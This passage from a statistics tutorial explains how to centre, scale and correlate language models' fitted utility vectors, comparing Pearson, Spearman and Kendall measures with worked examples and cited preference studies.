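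Other centers, such as the median, can be useful, but they give a different score. The median is less sensitive than the mean to an outcome that always loses and therefore has an arbitrary fitted utility. If the last entry of M1 were −12 instead of −2, the mean would be −2, and centering on it would give (4, 3, 2, 1, −10). Outcome d would then have a positive utility even though the model prefers three of the other four outcomes to it. The median would still be 0, so centering on it would leave d at −1, which is arguably more readable in a printed list of utilities.

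For computing similarity, the median has no such advantage. Pearson correlation subtracts the mean regardless of any earlier centering. A cosine computed on median-centered vectors is still affected by the distance between each vector's mean and median. That distance is never more than one standard deviation, so the cosine of two uncorrelated vectors cannot exceed 0.5. With a more typical distance of 0.3 standard deviations in both vectors, it is 0.08.

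Centering on a reference outcome is riskier because nothing limits how far that outcome is from the mean. Suppose researchers used the asteroid impact from Mazeika and colleagues' list as the reference, and two models each placed it three standard deviations below their own mean. The cosine similarity would be 0.9 even if the correlation over all 500 outcomes was zero.

### Vectors centered on the full list are not centered on part of it

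Researchers often compute similarity for part of a list, such as the political outcomes alone. A vector that averages zero over the whole list will usually not average zero over the part, so the similarity again depends on the zero point.

On outcomes a, b and c alone, the vectors are (2, 1, 0) and (1, −2, 0). The dot product is 2 − 2 + 0, so the cosine is 0. But the means are now 1 and −1/3, so the vectors need centering again. This gives (1, 0, −1) and (4/3, −5/3, 1/3), with a dot product of 1 and squared lengths of 2 and 14/3. The Pearson correlation is 1/√(28/3), or 0.33.

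The error can be much larger in a real list. Suppose a list mixes gifts with catastrophes, and the gifts alone have a mean utility of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in both models. The cosine over the gifts is then 0.9 even if the models' rankings of the gifts are unrelated. This value reflects both models' preference for gifts over the average item on the list. It doesn't measure whether they like the same gifts, but a reader who sees "similarity on gifts: 0.9" will probably think it does.

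Missing outcomes cause the same problem. If one model's fit lacks some outcomes, the analyst has to restrict both vectors to their shared outcomes before centering them. Software that computes a Pearson correlation centers the vectors automatically, so it gives the right result if it receives only the shared entries, but software that computes a cosine doesn't center them.

Zhou and Ackerman fitted each model's utilities separately in each of the four subject areas and centered all 28 vectors at zero. Their main test compared outcomes only within one ranking, so the choice of center could not affect it.

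Utilities fitted in different areas have different zero points. For DeepSeek V3.2, saving one Hindu has a utility of −2.87 and a nationwide ban on abortion has −2.65. The ban's higher number doesn't mean the model prefers it, because no comparison links the list of rescues to the list of policies, and each list has its own zero.

If someone joined the four vectors into one list of 610 utilities per model, the list would average zero and the Pearson correlation between two models would look ordinary, but it would measure agreement only within the four areas. Two models could disagree completely about whether saving lives matters more than tax policy and still have a correlation near 1.

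### When zero separates good from bad

The −2.87 also shows that a centered zero is not a neutral point. Every outcome in that area is a rescue, and saving one person has a negative utility because most of the outcomes save more people, up to 1,000. If the list had also included massacres, the same rescue could have had a positive utility without any change in the model's choices.

Sometimes a researcher wants to know where a model's neutral point lies. Suppose two models have utilities (5, 4, 3, 2, 1) and (−1, −2, −3, −4, −5), and that zero marks the line between good and bad. Their Pearson correlation is 1 because the gaps between outcomes are identical, but their uncentered cosine is −0.64. The first model would prefer any of the five outcomes to nothing, while the second would rather have none of them. Centering would erase this difference, which is the main one between the models, so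 there is a strong case for leaving such vectors uncentered.

Forced choices between single outcomes cannot determine this zero, so finding it requires extra questions. One approach is to add an outcome in which nothing changes and set its utility to zero. This is simple, but the meaning of "nothing changes" depends on what each model assumes about the present state of the world.

Preferences over bundles of outcomes can also locate the zero point. Suppose a fit gives (12, 11, 10, 9, 8) for outcomes a to e, and the true zero is at an unknown value z on that scale. Measured from the true zero, outcome a is worth 12 − z. If the model is indifferent between getting c and d together and getting a alone, and if the values of outcomes add up, then (10 − z) + (9 − z) = 12 − z. This gives z = 7, so all five outcomes are good. If the model is instead indifferent between c and d together and e alone,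 then z = 11, so a is good, b is neutral, and the other three are bad. The weakness of this method is that values don't always add. For example, a second car is usually worth less than the first, and a bundle may describe a situation that neither part describes alone.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) reports a zero point of this kind for language models, though for experiences rather than states of the world. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers put pairs of conversations into a model's context, formatted as if the model had taken part in them, and asked which one had made it "more happy / less sad". They then fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers and estimated the boundary between good and bad experiences.

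On the resulting scale, positive personal reflection has a value of +2.30, coding and debugging +0.70, tedious tasks −0.33 and attempts to jailbreak the model −1.63. Legal and compliance tasks, at +0.13, and nonsensical input, at −0.04, are so close to zero that a small error in the zero point could change their signs. The 18 published values average −0.005, so centering them would change almost nothing. If each model's own values also averaged close to zero, cosine similarity and Pearson correlation would be nearly equal for these categories.

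For now, the zero is a reasonable estimate with only indirect behavioral support. The researchers gave models a function for ending a conversation and found that models used it more in conversations with low utility, which is evidence that the scale runs in the right direction. But the correlation between utility and stopping would be the same wherever the researchers put the zero, so it cannot confirm the zero's position. A better test would check whether the models' behavior changes near zero. Williams adds that the correlation was much stronger in some models than in others, and that models may have just learned to end conversations on inappropriate topics. The study also did not test whether models try to prolong conversations that score above zero.

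Even a correct zero point doesn't make the uncentered cosine a good summary. Temperatures in kelvins have a true physical zero, but the monthly averages of Oslo and Cape Town have a cosine above 0.99 even though their seasons are opposite. The cosine is high because all the readings are far above absolute zero and vary little by comparison. Two models with positive utilities for nearly every outcome on a list will score high for the same reason.

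In the earlier formula, the uncentered cosine depends on three numbers: the correlation r, and each model's mean utility in standard deviations from zero, p and q. Reporting these three numbers would be clearer than reporting only the cosine. For the pair with opposite signs, the cosine is −0.64, r is 1, p is 2.1 and q is −2.1. Unlike the cosine alone, r, p and q show that the models rank the outcomes identically but disagree about whether any of them is worth having.

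## Deciding whether to divide by the standard deviation

Centering fixes the zero of a utility vector but leaves its unit as it was. Suppose a third model has utilities one fifth the size of the first model's:

M3 = 0.2 × M1 = (0.4, 0.2, 0, −0.2, −0.4)

M3 ranks the outcomes exactly as M1 does, and the Pearson correlation between their utilities is 1. But M3 chooses much less consistently, picking a over e only 69 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for M1. Dividing each vector by its standard deviation makes the two vectors identical, so an analyst has to decide whether the difference in consistency matters before removing it.

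### Which measures depend on scale

Multiplying a utility vector by a positive number does not change its cosine similarity or Pearson correlation with another vector. It does not change their rank correlation either, because the outcomes stay in the same order. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore makes no difference to a comparison that uses only these measures.

Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between matching entries, depends on scale. The distance between M1 and M3 is 2.53, while the distance between M3 and its own reversal, (−0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.4), is 1.26. M3 is therefore closer to a vector with the opposite preferences than to M1, which has the same ranking. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem for reward functions, which score an AI agent's actions so that training can steer it toward higher totals.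 Multiplying a reward function by a positive constant can move it arbitrarily far from the original without changing which behavior it favors. A very small reward function can also be arbitrarily close to its negative, even though the two favor opposite behavior.

Still, the distances do reflect how much the models' choices differ. Averaged over the ten pairs, the choice probabilities of the first and third models differ by 25 percentage points, while those of the third model and its reversal differ by only 20. Two nearly indifferent models give similar answers, whatever their slight preferences are. The scale is therefore worth keeping for predicting how often two models' answers will differ, but it should be removed when comparing whether they favor the same things.

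Some researchers measure disagreement about each outcome by taking the standard deviation of its utility across models, as Mazeika and colleagues do in one of their plots. M1 and M3 both rank a first and c third, but their standard deviation is 0.8 for a and 0 for c, so it looks as if they disagree about a and agree about c. If every model in a group became half as decisive, these standard deviations would all halve, and the group would seem to have converged.

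Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, has the same weakness. Researchers often use it to draw a map with one point per model. If we add a fourth model, M4 = 0.2 × M2, then M3 and M4 are 0.89 apart on the map, although their correlation is 0, and each is 2.53 from the model whose ranking it shares. A reader would probably see M3 and M4 as a cluster of two similar models near the center. If we standardize first, M3 is at the same point as M1, and M4 is at the same point as M2.

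Averaging vectors gives more weight to the longer ones. The average of M2 and M3 is (0.7, −0.9, 0, 0.9, −0.7), which has a correlation of 0.98 with M2 and 0.20 with M3. If we standardize both vectors first, the average has a correlation of 0.71 with each. An "average model" built from raw utilities therefore mostly reflects the preferences of the most decisive models in the group.

### Distance between standardized vectors

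After standardizing, Euclidean distance contains the same information as Pearson correlation. Let u and v be standardized vectors with n entries. Each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its squared entries sum to n. The correlation r is the average product of matching entries, so the products sum to nr. Then

Σ(uᵢ − vᵢ)² = Σuᵢ² + Σvᵢ² − 2Σuᵢvᵢ = n + n − 2nr = 2n(1 − r)

Standardized M1 and M2 have r = 0 and n = 5, so their squared distance is 10. Standardized M1 and its reversal have r = −1 and a squared distance of 20, the largest possible for five outcomes. The Personality Project, a site with teaching material on personality research, gives the identity as D² = 2(1 − r), where D² is the squared distance divided by the number of entries. Squared distances for lists of different lengths are comparable only after this division.

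Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, turn the correlation into a distance between 0 and 1, which they call the Pearson distance:

√((1 − r)/2)

The Pearson distance between two utility vectors is half the Euclidean distance between them after centering each and scaling it to unit length. It is 0 for a perfect positive correlation, 0.71 for no correlation, and 1 for a perfect negative correlation.

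The square root makes the measure obey the triangle inequality, so the direct distance between two points is never greater than the distance by way of a third. The simpler 1 − r breaks this rule. If two uncorrelated models each have a correlation of 0.71 with a third, 1 − r puts them 1 apart directly but only 0.58 apart by way of the third. With the Pearson distance, a researcher can compare many models to one reference and work out the farthest apart any two of them could be. Two models that each have a correlation of 0.9 with the reference are at most 0.45 apart, so their correlation with each other is at least 0.6.

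Gleave and colleagues ignore scale because multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change the best course of action. That reasoning applies to utilities only if we care about what a model would choose without noise. Even for reward functions, scale affects how much is at stake. Gleave and colleagues prove that the reward an agent loses by optimizing the wrong function has an upper limit proportional to the Pearson distance times the size of the true reward function.

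### Elevation, scatter and shape

Psychologists faced the same choice when they compared people's scores on a battery of tests. In 1953, Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser divided such a profile of scores into three parts, summarized in *Person-Target Profiling* (2003). Elevation is the mean of the scores. Scatter is the square root of the summed squared deviations from that mean, which equals the standard deviation times √n. Shape is what remains after equating the profiles' elevation and scatter. *Some New Measures of Profile Dissimilarity* (Budescu, 1980) traces the division to Raymond Cattell, who called the parts level, scatter and shape in 1949.

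We can split the squared distance between any two vectors the same way. With s for a standard deviation,

Σ(uᵢ − vᵢ)² = n(ū − v̄)² + n(s_u − s_v)² + 2n·s_u·s_v·(1 − r)

The three terms measure differences in elevation, scatter and shape. The distance between M1 and M3 comes entirely from scatter (the terms are 0, 6.4 and 0), and the distance between M1 and M2 comes entirely from shape (0, 0 and 20). The shape term contains both standard deviations, so a disagreement about ranking adds little to the distance when either model is close to indifferent.

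Each normalization removes one of the parts:

| Treatment | What still affects the distance | Measure that ignores the same parts |
|---|---|---|
| None | Elevation, scatter and shape | None |
| Centering | Scatter and shape | Covariance |
| Standardizing | Shape | Pearson correlation |

Budescu notes that psychologists liked raw distance partly because it reflects elevation, scatter and shape. That is reasonable for test scores, since a person who scores high on everything differs from one who scores low on everything. But the elevation of a utility vector is usually arbitrary. Its scatter is worth keeping after a Bradley-Terry fit, but not after a Thurstonian fit with a free σ for every outcome, so in the Thurstonian case only shape is left to compare.

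Budescu defines shape more narrowly, as the order of a profile's scores regardless of the gaps between them. A rank correlation measures how closely two profiles agree in this sense.

### Standardizing a weak preference enlarges its noise

Dividing a utility vector by a small standard deviation magnifies its errors along with its utilities. Suppose each model answers twenty questions about every pair. The standard error of the fitted gap between a and b (the typical size of the gap's sampling error) is then about 0.40 for the first model and 0.29 for the third.

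| | True gap | Standard error | Standardized gap | Standardized error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 1 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Third model | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.0 |

The third model's raw estimate is the more precise one, because answers near 50–50 give more information about a gap than answers near certainty. After standardizing, its error is larger than the gap itself. The two standardized vectors look equally informative, so a reader can't tell from them that one is mostly noise.

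A completely indifferent model has equal true utilities for all outcomes, but with five outcomes and twenty answers per pair, chance alone would still give its fitted utilities a standard deviation of about 0.18. Standardizing multiplies these errors by more than five and produces a vector with the same spread as M1's.

Computing a Pearson correlation doesn't avoid the problem, because the formula also divides by each vector's standard deviation. The indifferent model's correlation with M1 would be above 0.5 or below -0.5 about 39 percent of the time. Its average over many repetitions would be 0, which a reader would interpret as the two models having unrelated preferences, when the indifferent model has none.

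A utility vector should therefore be standardized only if its standard deviation is clearly above what an indifferent model would produce. If each pair of n outcomes is compared m times, an indifferent model's Bradley-Terry utilities have a standard deviation a little under 2/√(mn). When a vector's standard deviation is not clearly above that value, reporting that the model is close to indifferent is more accurate than reporting a correlation.

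### Testing whether two models differ only in scale

Researchers who study consumer and travel choices have long had to distinguish differences in preferences from differences in noise. They usually estimate coefficients for the effects of features such as price or travel time on utility. In 1993, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere argued that the coefficients from two datasets can differ even when the underlying preferences are identical. Hensher, Louviere and Swait restate the argument in *Conjoint Preference Elicitation Methods in the Broader Context of Random Utility Theory* (1999). An estimated coefficient is the product λβ, where β is the effect of the feature and λ shrinks as the noise grows. Researchers cannot separate λ from β using a single dataset, but if two datasets share the same β's, they can estimate the ratio of the two λ's.

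If preferences match, plotting one set of coefficients against the other gives points on a straight line through the origin, with a slope equal to the ratio of the λ's. The same holds for centered utility vectors. Plotting M3 against M1 gives a line with a slope of 0.2, while plotting M2 against M1 gives scattered points.

Estimated coefficients contain sampling error, so the points will never lie exactly on a line. Swait and Louviere's test checks whether they depart from it by more than chance would explain. The researcher fits the two datasets separately and adds up their log-likelihoods, the logarithms of the probability that each fit gives to the recorded choices. The researcher then fits both datasets jointly, with one shared set of coefficients and one extra number that rescales them all for the second dataset. The joint fit's log-likelihood is never higher than the sum from the separate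 fits. If preferences match, twice the difference follows a chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, where K is the number of shared coefficients. A Bradley-Terry fit of n outcomes has n − 1 free utilities, so the test has n − 2 degrees of freedom.

If the data pass this test, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives' names influence stated choice outputs?*, follow it with a second test, which has one degree of freedom and compares the joint fit with a stricter one that also forces the scales to be equal. They applied both tests to the travel choices of Beijing residents, who had answered questions in four formats, and found no significant effect of format on the coefficients. They also warn against comparing the raw coefficients across formats, because each separate fit has its own scale.

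If the twenty answers per pair from M1 and M3 match the predicted probabilities exactly, the loss in the first step is zero. The statistic in the second step is about 40, far above the usual 5 percent threshold of 3.84. We would conclude that the two models have the same pattern of utilities but different amounts of noise. M1 and M2 would fail the first step because they rank b and d in opposite orders, and multiplying by a positive factor cannot reverse a preference.

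Hensher and colleagues count more than a dozen applications of the test with few serious rejections. In one, travelers in the Netherlands both chose between rail and car and rated how strongly they preferred one to the other. The coefficients were proportional with a ratio of 0.27, so the noise was almost four times as wide in the ratings as in the choices. Other data fail the test. *Incorporating end-users' voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention* reports different preferences in South Africa and Zimbabwe, with a chi-square statistic of 44.47. The researchers therefore could not test for a difference in scale and analyzed the two countries separately. Davis, Burton and Kragt cite a related warning from Hess and Rose (2012) that even models in which both scale and preferences vary between respondents may fail to separate the two.

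Hensher and colleagues leave out constants attached to particular options, because these absorb the effects of features the researcher didn't measure and so can differ between datasets. A utility vector consists entirely of such constants, which limits the test for language models. Comparing them still seems acceptable when both models read identical descriptions, since we want to compare the models' overall reactions to each description.

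Sample size is the bigger difficulty. With hundreds of outcomes and many thousands of answers, the test will detect tiny departures from proportionality, and models from different companies surely have some. A rejection would therefore be weak evidence about how similar the models are, and the correlation is a better measure. The test is more informative when we have a specific reason to expect a pure change of scale, for example when comparing the same model at two temperatures or before and after further training.

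### What to divide by

The standard deviation is the usual divisor, but Skalse and colleagues allow any norm. A norm is a measure of a vector's size that doubles when the vector doubles, is zero only for the zero vector, and obeys the triangle inequality. For centered vectors, the standard deviation and the range (the highest entry minus the lowest) are both norms. The interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, is a robust measure of spread, meaning that a few extreme entries barely affect it. But it is not a norm, because it is zero whenever the middle half of the outcomes are tied, even if other outcomes differ.

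The table shows the gap between b and c in M1 under each divisor, and how that gap changes if a's fitted utility rises from 2 to 8.

| Divisor | Gap in M1 | Gap when a is 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Range | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Interquartile range | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Dividing by the standard deviation suits questions about shape, provided no outcome has an extreme and poorly determined utility. The standard deviation is also the only one of these divisors for which the distance identity holds, so distances, maps and correlations all agree.

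The range is easy to read and suits a chart, but it depends entirely on the top and bottom outcomes, whose fitted utilities are often the least reliable. Range scaling makes more sense when researchers have fixed the endpoints. In the HIV study, the importance of each implant feature is the difference between the highest and lowest preference weights among the versions offered. The researchers then rescale these differences so that the most important feature gets a 10.

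Dividing by a robust measure of spread keeps one arbitrary, extreme utility from changing the scale of the others, which helps when averaging utilities or comparing particular gaps across models. The Pearson correlation remains just as sensitive to that utility, because its formula divides by the standard deviation regardless of earlier scaling. The extreme utility also stays in the vector and can dominate a Euclidean distance or a map. Removing that outcome or capping its utility deals with the extreme value more directly.

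Leaving the utilities in noise units is best when the question is about choice frequencies, such as whether training made a model more consistent. This requires the same choice formula, σ convention, penalty, temperature and prompts for every model. If any of these differ, a difference in spread may come from the procedure.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had good reason to standardize. They asked Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight Google model, which of two tasks it would rather complete. The model answered as its default assistant and under six prompted personas, including a mathematician, a slacker who avoids effort, and an "evil" character who enjoys cruelty. The pool had 6,000 tasks, and they fitted a separate Thurstonian model to each persona's choices. Correlations between the seven utility vectors ranged from −0.27, between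 the slacker and the evil persona, to 0.51, between the mathematician and a power-seeking strategist.

Those correlations did not need standardized utilities. Gilg and colleagues standardized within each persona for a different purpose, a chart comparing personas by their average utility for tasks on each topic, such as math or fiction. They explain that each fit leaves the shift and scale of the utilities undetermined. Without standardizing, a persona whose fit used a smaller unit would seem to feel more strongly about every topic. Because of the standardizing, the chart shows which topics a persona favors relative to others but not how consistently it chooses them.

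The correlations are low partly because of how Gilg and colleagues picked the personas. They wanted a varied set, so they grouped candidates with similar preferences and took one from each group, treating a correlation above 0.75 as redundant. But personas do seem to matter. When Gilg and colleagues told the model only that it was a helpful assistant, its utilities on 200 tasks correlated at 0.975 with its default utilities.

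### Reporting decisiveness beside the correlation

A correlation leaves out how consistently each model chooses, so it should come with a number for that. Nutter and colleagues use a measure called μ-decisiveness:

decisiveness = average of |2P(x over y) − 1| over all pairs of outcomes

P is the choice probability predicted from the fitted utilities. A pair counts as 0 if the model is equally likely to choose either outcome, and as 1 if it always chooses the same one. Decisiveness is 0.69 for the first and second models and 0.20 for the third. Adding 1 and dividing by 2 gives the average probability of choosing the favored outcome, which is 85 percent for the first two models and 60 percent for the third.

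The paper studies the use of synthetic documents to train a new belief or habit into a model. It compares training the finished chatbot directly with grafting, its name for training an earlier version of the model and then adding the resulting changes to the finished one. The table gives decisiveness multiplied by 100.

| Model | Before training | Direct training | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
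| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.7 | 56.8 | 63.4 |

Direct training lowered Qwen3-14B's average probability of choosing its favored item from 83 to 67 percent. The figures for Qwen and Llama are averages over four trained habits, and grafting did better on all four in both models. The DeepSeek row is weaker evidence because it comes from one habit and one training run. Nutter and colleagues distinguish the drop in probability from a change in what the model prefers, since changing preferences may be the purpose of the training. A correlation between the utilities before and after training could detect a change in the pattern of preferences, but it would stay at 1 if training only shrank every utility by the same factor.

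Decisiveness has some advantages over the standard deviation as a measure of spread. It uses only probabilities, so a Bradley-Terry fit and a Thurstonian fit of the same choices should give similar values. It also works when each outcome has its own σ, whereas the standard deviation of the μ's is then arbitrary. And an outcome that always loses adds at most 1 per pair, however extreme its fitted utility.

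For the first and third models, a full report would include a correlation of 1 and decisiveness of 0.69 and 0.20. For the first and second, it would include a correlation of 0 and decisiveness of 0.69 for both. These figures are comparable only if the models answered the same questions at the same temperature, with the same treatment of option order. Decisiveness also depends on the list of outcomes: the first model's is 0.56 on a, b and c alone, which are closer together than the full list.

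## Choosing between Pearson and rank correlation

Pearson correlation ignores a vector's shift and scale, but it uses the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities. If a fit stretches some gaps and compresses others, centering and standardizing won't correct the distortion. Rank correlations avoid this problem by using only the order of the outcomes, but they discard all information about how strong each preference is.

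### Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau

Spearman's rho is the Pearson correlation of two lists of ranks. For each model, we replace the lowest utility with 1, the next lowest with 2, and so on up to n. If no outcomes tie, a shortcut gives the same result:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between an outcome's two ranks.

Kendall's tau is the share of outcome pairs that both models put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.60 therefore means that 80 percent of pairs agree and 20 percent disagree, as *Correlation analysis in clinical and experimental studies* explains. Tau is easy to interpret for utility vectors because a fitted utility model predicts that the outcome with the higher utility wins more than half the time, so tau measures how often two language models favor the same outcome. M1 and M2 agree on five of their ten pairs,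 so their tau is 0.

Take two new vectors, u = (1, 2, 3, 4, −10) and v = (4, 3, 2, 1, −10), where a to d are gifts and e is an asteroid impact.

| Outcome | u | v | Rank in u | Rank in v | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| b | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| c | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| d | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| e | −10 | −10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The squared rank differences sum to 20, so ρ = 1 − 120/120 = 0. The models agree on the four pairs that include e and disagree on the six pairs of gifts, so tau is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The Pearson correlation is 120/130, or 0.92. A reader who saw only 0.92 would conclude that the models have nearly the same preferences, although they rank the gifts in opposite orders.

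Pearson correlation is the cosine of the two models' lists of gaps, so each pair of outcomes adds the product of its two gaps to the numerator. The four pairs with e add 620 in total and the six pairs of gifts add −20, which is why the correlation is as high as 0.92. Tau is the same calculation with every gap replaced by +1 or −1, so the six disagreements outweigh the four agreements.

The −10 is also unlikely to be a real measurement. The smallest gap between e and a gift is 11, which under Bradley-Terry means the model would choose the asteroid over that gift about once in 60,000 answers. Nobody collects that many, so the size of the gap depends on the ridge penalty or on when the fitting program stops. If the program had put e at −5 for both models, the Pearson correlation would be 0.80, and at −20 it would be 0.98, but rho and tau would be the same in either case.

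Rho and tau stay the same under any change to the utilities that preserves their order, but Pearson correlation can change. For example, the Pearson correlation between M1 and its own Bradley-Terry strengths, the exponentials of its utilities that some software prints, is 0.89, while both rank correlations are 1. Similarly, M1 and (100, 3, 2, 1, 0) have the same order but a Pearson correlation of 0.72. If only the order of the utilities were meaningful, as Mazeika and colleagues' description implies, rank correlation would be the only valid choice.

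### When small differences should not count

Ranks have the opposite weakness. Suppose two models have these utilities:

(3, 0.1, 0, −0.1, −3)

(3, −0.1, 0, 0.1, −3)

Both models rate a far above the other options and e far below them. They are almost indifferent among b, c and d, which they rank in opposite orders. The first model would choose b over d 55 percent of the time and the second 45 percent, a difference that twenty answers per pair could not detect. The Pearson correlation is 0.998, but rho is 0.6 and tau is 0.4. Pearson correlation is the better summary here, since the models would behave almost identically.

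Real lists contain many pairs of outcomes with nearly equal utilities. With 500 outcomes whose utilities mostly lie between −3 and 3, neighbors in the ranking are typically about 0.01 apart, and their order is largely due to chance. These chance reorderings move an outcome by only a few places, so they barely affect rho on a long list. They matter more on short lists and when a large group of outcomes has nearly the same utility.

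Pearson correlation is also more precise when both sets of utilities are normally distributed. In *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes*, de Winter, Gosling and Potter (2016) drew many random samples from populations with known correlations. With normal distributions and a true correlation of 0.8, Spearman's rho varied up to 18 percent more from sample to sample than Pearson correlation did. At a true correlation of 0.2, the difference was under 1 percent.

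### Extreme values and the wrong noise curve

De Winter and colleagues found the reverse for heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are common. For two skewed variables with a correlation of 0.4, Pearson correlation varied about 26 percent more than rho in samples of roughly 200. They also sampled from a survey in which about 9,000 drivers reported how often they made various errors, and most answered "never". On average, a sample's rho was closer to the full survey's Pearson correlation than the sample's own Pearson correlation was.

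A single outlier can change Pearson correlation more than rank correlation (rho), because an outlier can be at most first or last in a ranking, however far it lies from the other points. In a simulation by de Winter and colleagues, 200 points had a Pearson correlation of 0.23 and a rho of 0.22. When they added one point, Pearson correlation ranged from 0.10 to 0.31 depending on where they put it, while rho stayed between 0.20 and 0.23.

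That protection weakens as extreme outcomes increase in number. *Applications of robust estimators of covariance in examination of inter-laboratory study data* (2018) summarizes earlier work on outliers placed to do the most damage. Both rank correlations resisted these outliers well when they made up 1 percent of the data, which would be 5 outcomes on a list of 500. At 5 percent, or 25 outcomes, the effects became appreciable, though they were smaller for tau. In *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed*, one distant point raised the Pearson correlation between two unrelated variables and barely affected rho, but a hundred such points inflated both.

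Catastrophes on a mixed list can raise the rank correlation between two models. Suppose that 100 of 500 outcomes are catastrophes, that both models put all of them below the other 400, and that the models' orders within each group are unrelated. Spearman's rho would be about 0.48 and Kendall's tau about 0.32. Switching to ranks keeps one arbitrary utility from dominating the correlation, but it doesn't remove the agreement that comes from nearly every model preferring gifts to catastrophes.

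Ranks are more helpful when the formula has the wrong noise curve. As an earlier table of gaps showed, Bradley-Terry and Thurstonian units diverge for strong preferences, so changing the formula can change the Pearson correlation. The order is much more stable. If every pair has the same number of answers, a Bradley-Terry fit always ranks outcomes by their total wins, because the best-fitting utilities predict each outcome's observed wins exactly and predicted wins rise with utility. Counting wins doesn't require choosing a noise curve. The rule fails when researchers ask about some pairs more than others, because an outcome may then win often only because it had weak opponents.

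### Ties and neutral answers

When outcomes tie, each usually gets the average of the ranks they share, so two outcomes tied for ranks 3 and 4 both get 3.5. The analyst then computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks, because the shortcut formula for rank correlation is not exact when there are ties.

A tied pair is neither an agreement nor a disagreement, so tau needs an adjustment too. When M1 is compared with (2, 0, 0, 0, −2), which ties the middle three outcomes, seven pairs agree, none disagree, and three are tied in the second vector. Dividing by all ten pairs gives 0.7. The common version, tau-b, divides instead by the square root of 10 × 7, where 10 and 7 are the numbers of untied pairs in each vector, and gives 0.84. Yamasaki (2026) prefers tau to rho in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, partly because tau is more stable when there are ties.

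Fitted utilities almost never tie exactly, so these adjustments don't apply automatically when a model is nearly indifferent. One option is to treat a pair as tied when the predicted choice probability is between 0.4 and 0.6, which corresponds to a utility gap below about 0.41 in a Bradley-Terry model. In the earlier example with three nearly equal outcomes, this would leave seven untied pairs, all in agreement, and raise tau-b from 0.4 to 1. The cutoff is arbitrary, so it is best to choose it before computing any correlations and to report the share of pairs it removes.

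Another option is to let the language model say that it has no preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects a rank correlation. For each of 24 models, they compared two rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. The stated ranking came from abstract questions about which of two values should take priority. The revealed ranking came from 3,000 dilemmas in which the model chose between two actions. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for the values behind the other. They then ranked the values from these results using Elo, the rating system used in chess.

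Mahajan and colleagues ran three versions of the comparison. When they forced a choice in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, rho between the stated and revealed rankings varied widely across models. They then allowed "equal" and "depends" as answers to the abstract questions only, and left these answers out of the ranking. Correlations rose markedly, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. When they also allowed neutral answers to the dilemmas, rho fell to near zero or below for many models.

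The rise is good evidence that forcing a model to answer questions on which it is nearly indifferent can add noise to its ranking. The fall is harder to interpret, because some models gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas, which left few choices from which to build a ranking. Even with complete data, two unrelated rankings of 16 items have a rho beyond ±0.26 about a third of the time. A rho near zero could mean that a model acts against its stated priorities, or just that the revealed ranking is mostly noise. Mahajan and colleagues favor the second explanation and call the correlation an unreliable summary in this condition.

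They dropped neutral answers because keeping them would create widespread ties. But dropping them can exaggerate a weak preference. Each value appeared in 150 of the abstract questions. If the model chose a value once and answered "depends" to the other 149 questions, that value's win rate would be 100 percent, and it would share first place. Counting each neutral answer as half a win would give 50.3 percent, which better describes a model with almost no preference. Zhou and Ackerman similarly used half-votes for answers that their program could not read as a choice of either option.

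### Giving more weight to the top

Tau counts a disagreement about the best two outcomes the same as a disagreement about two in the middle. If we care mostly about what a model would pursue, we can give pairs near the top more weight. One common scheme gives each outcome a weight of 1 divided by its position from the top, and gives each pair the sum of its two outcomes' weights. The weighted tau is the total weight of the agreeing pairs minus the total weight of the disagreeing pairs, divided by the total weight of all pairs.

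For the vectors with the asteroid, this gives −0.37 instead of −0.2, because the models disagree about all the outcomes near the top. Counting positions from the bottom gives +0.16. The sign depends on which end of the list gets more weight, so the choice of weights has to depend on the research question. A study of what models try to avoid has good reason to emphasize the bottom, but the utilities there are often the least reliable.

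### When Pearson and Spearman disagree

If two sets of utilities follow a joint normal distribution, the three measures have a fixed relation. The table uses formulas from de Winter and colleagues, and its last column converts tau into the share of pairs that both sets order the same way.

| Pearson | Spearman | Kendall | Pairs ordered alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 60% |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 67% |
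| 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 75% |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 86% |

Tau is much lower than Pearson or Spearman for the same degree of agreement, so a tau of 0.5 in one paper and a Pearson correlation of 0.7 in another may describe equally similar models. Pearson and Spearman never differ by more than 0.018 under these conditions, so a difference of 0.1 or more between them on a long list is a sign of something other than sampling noise.

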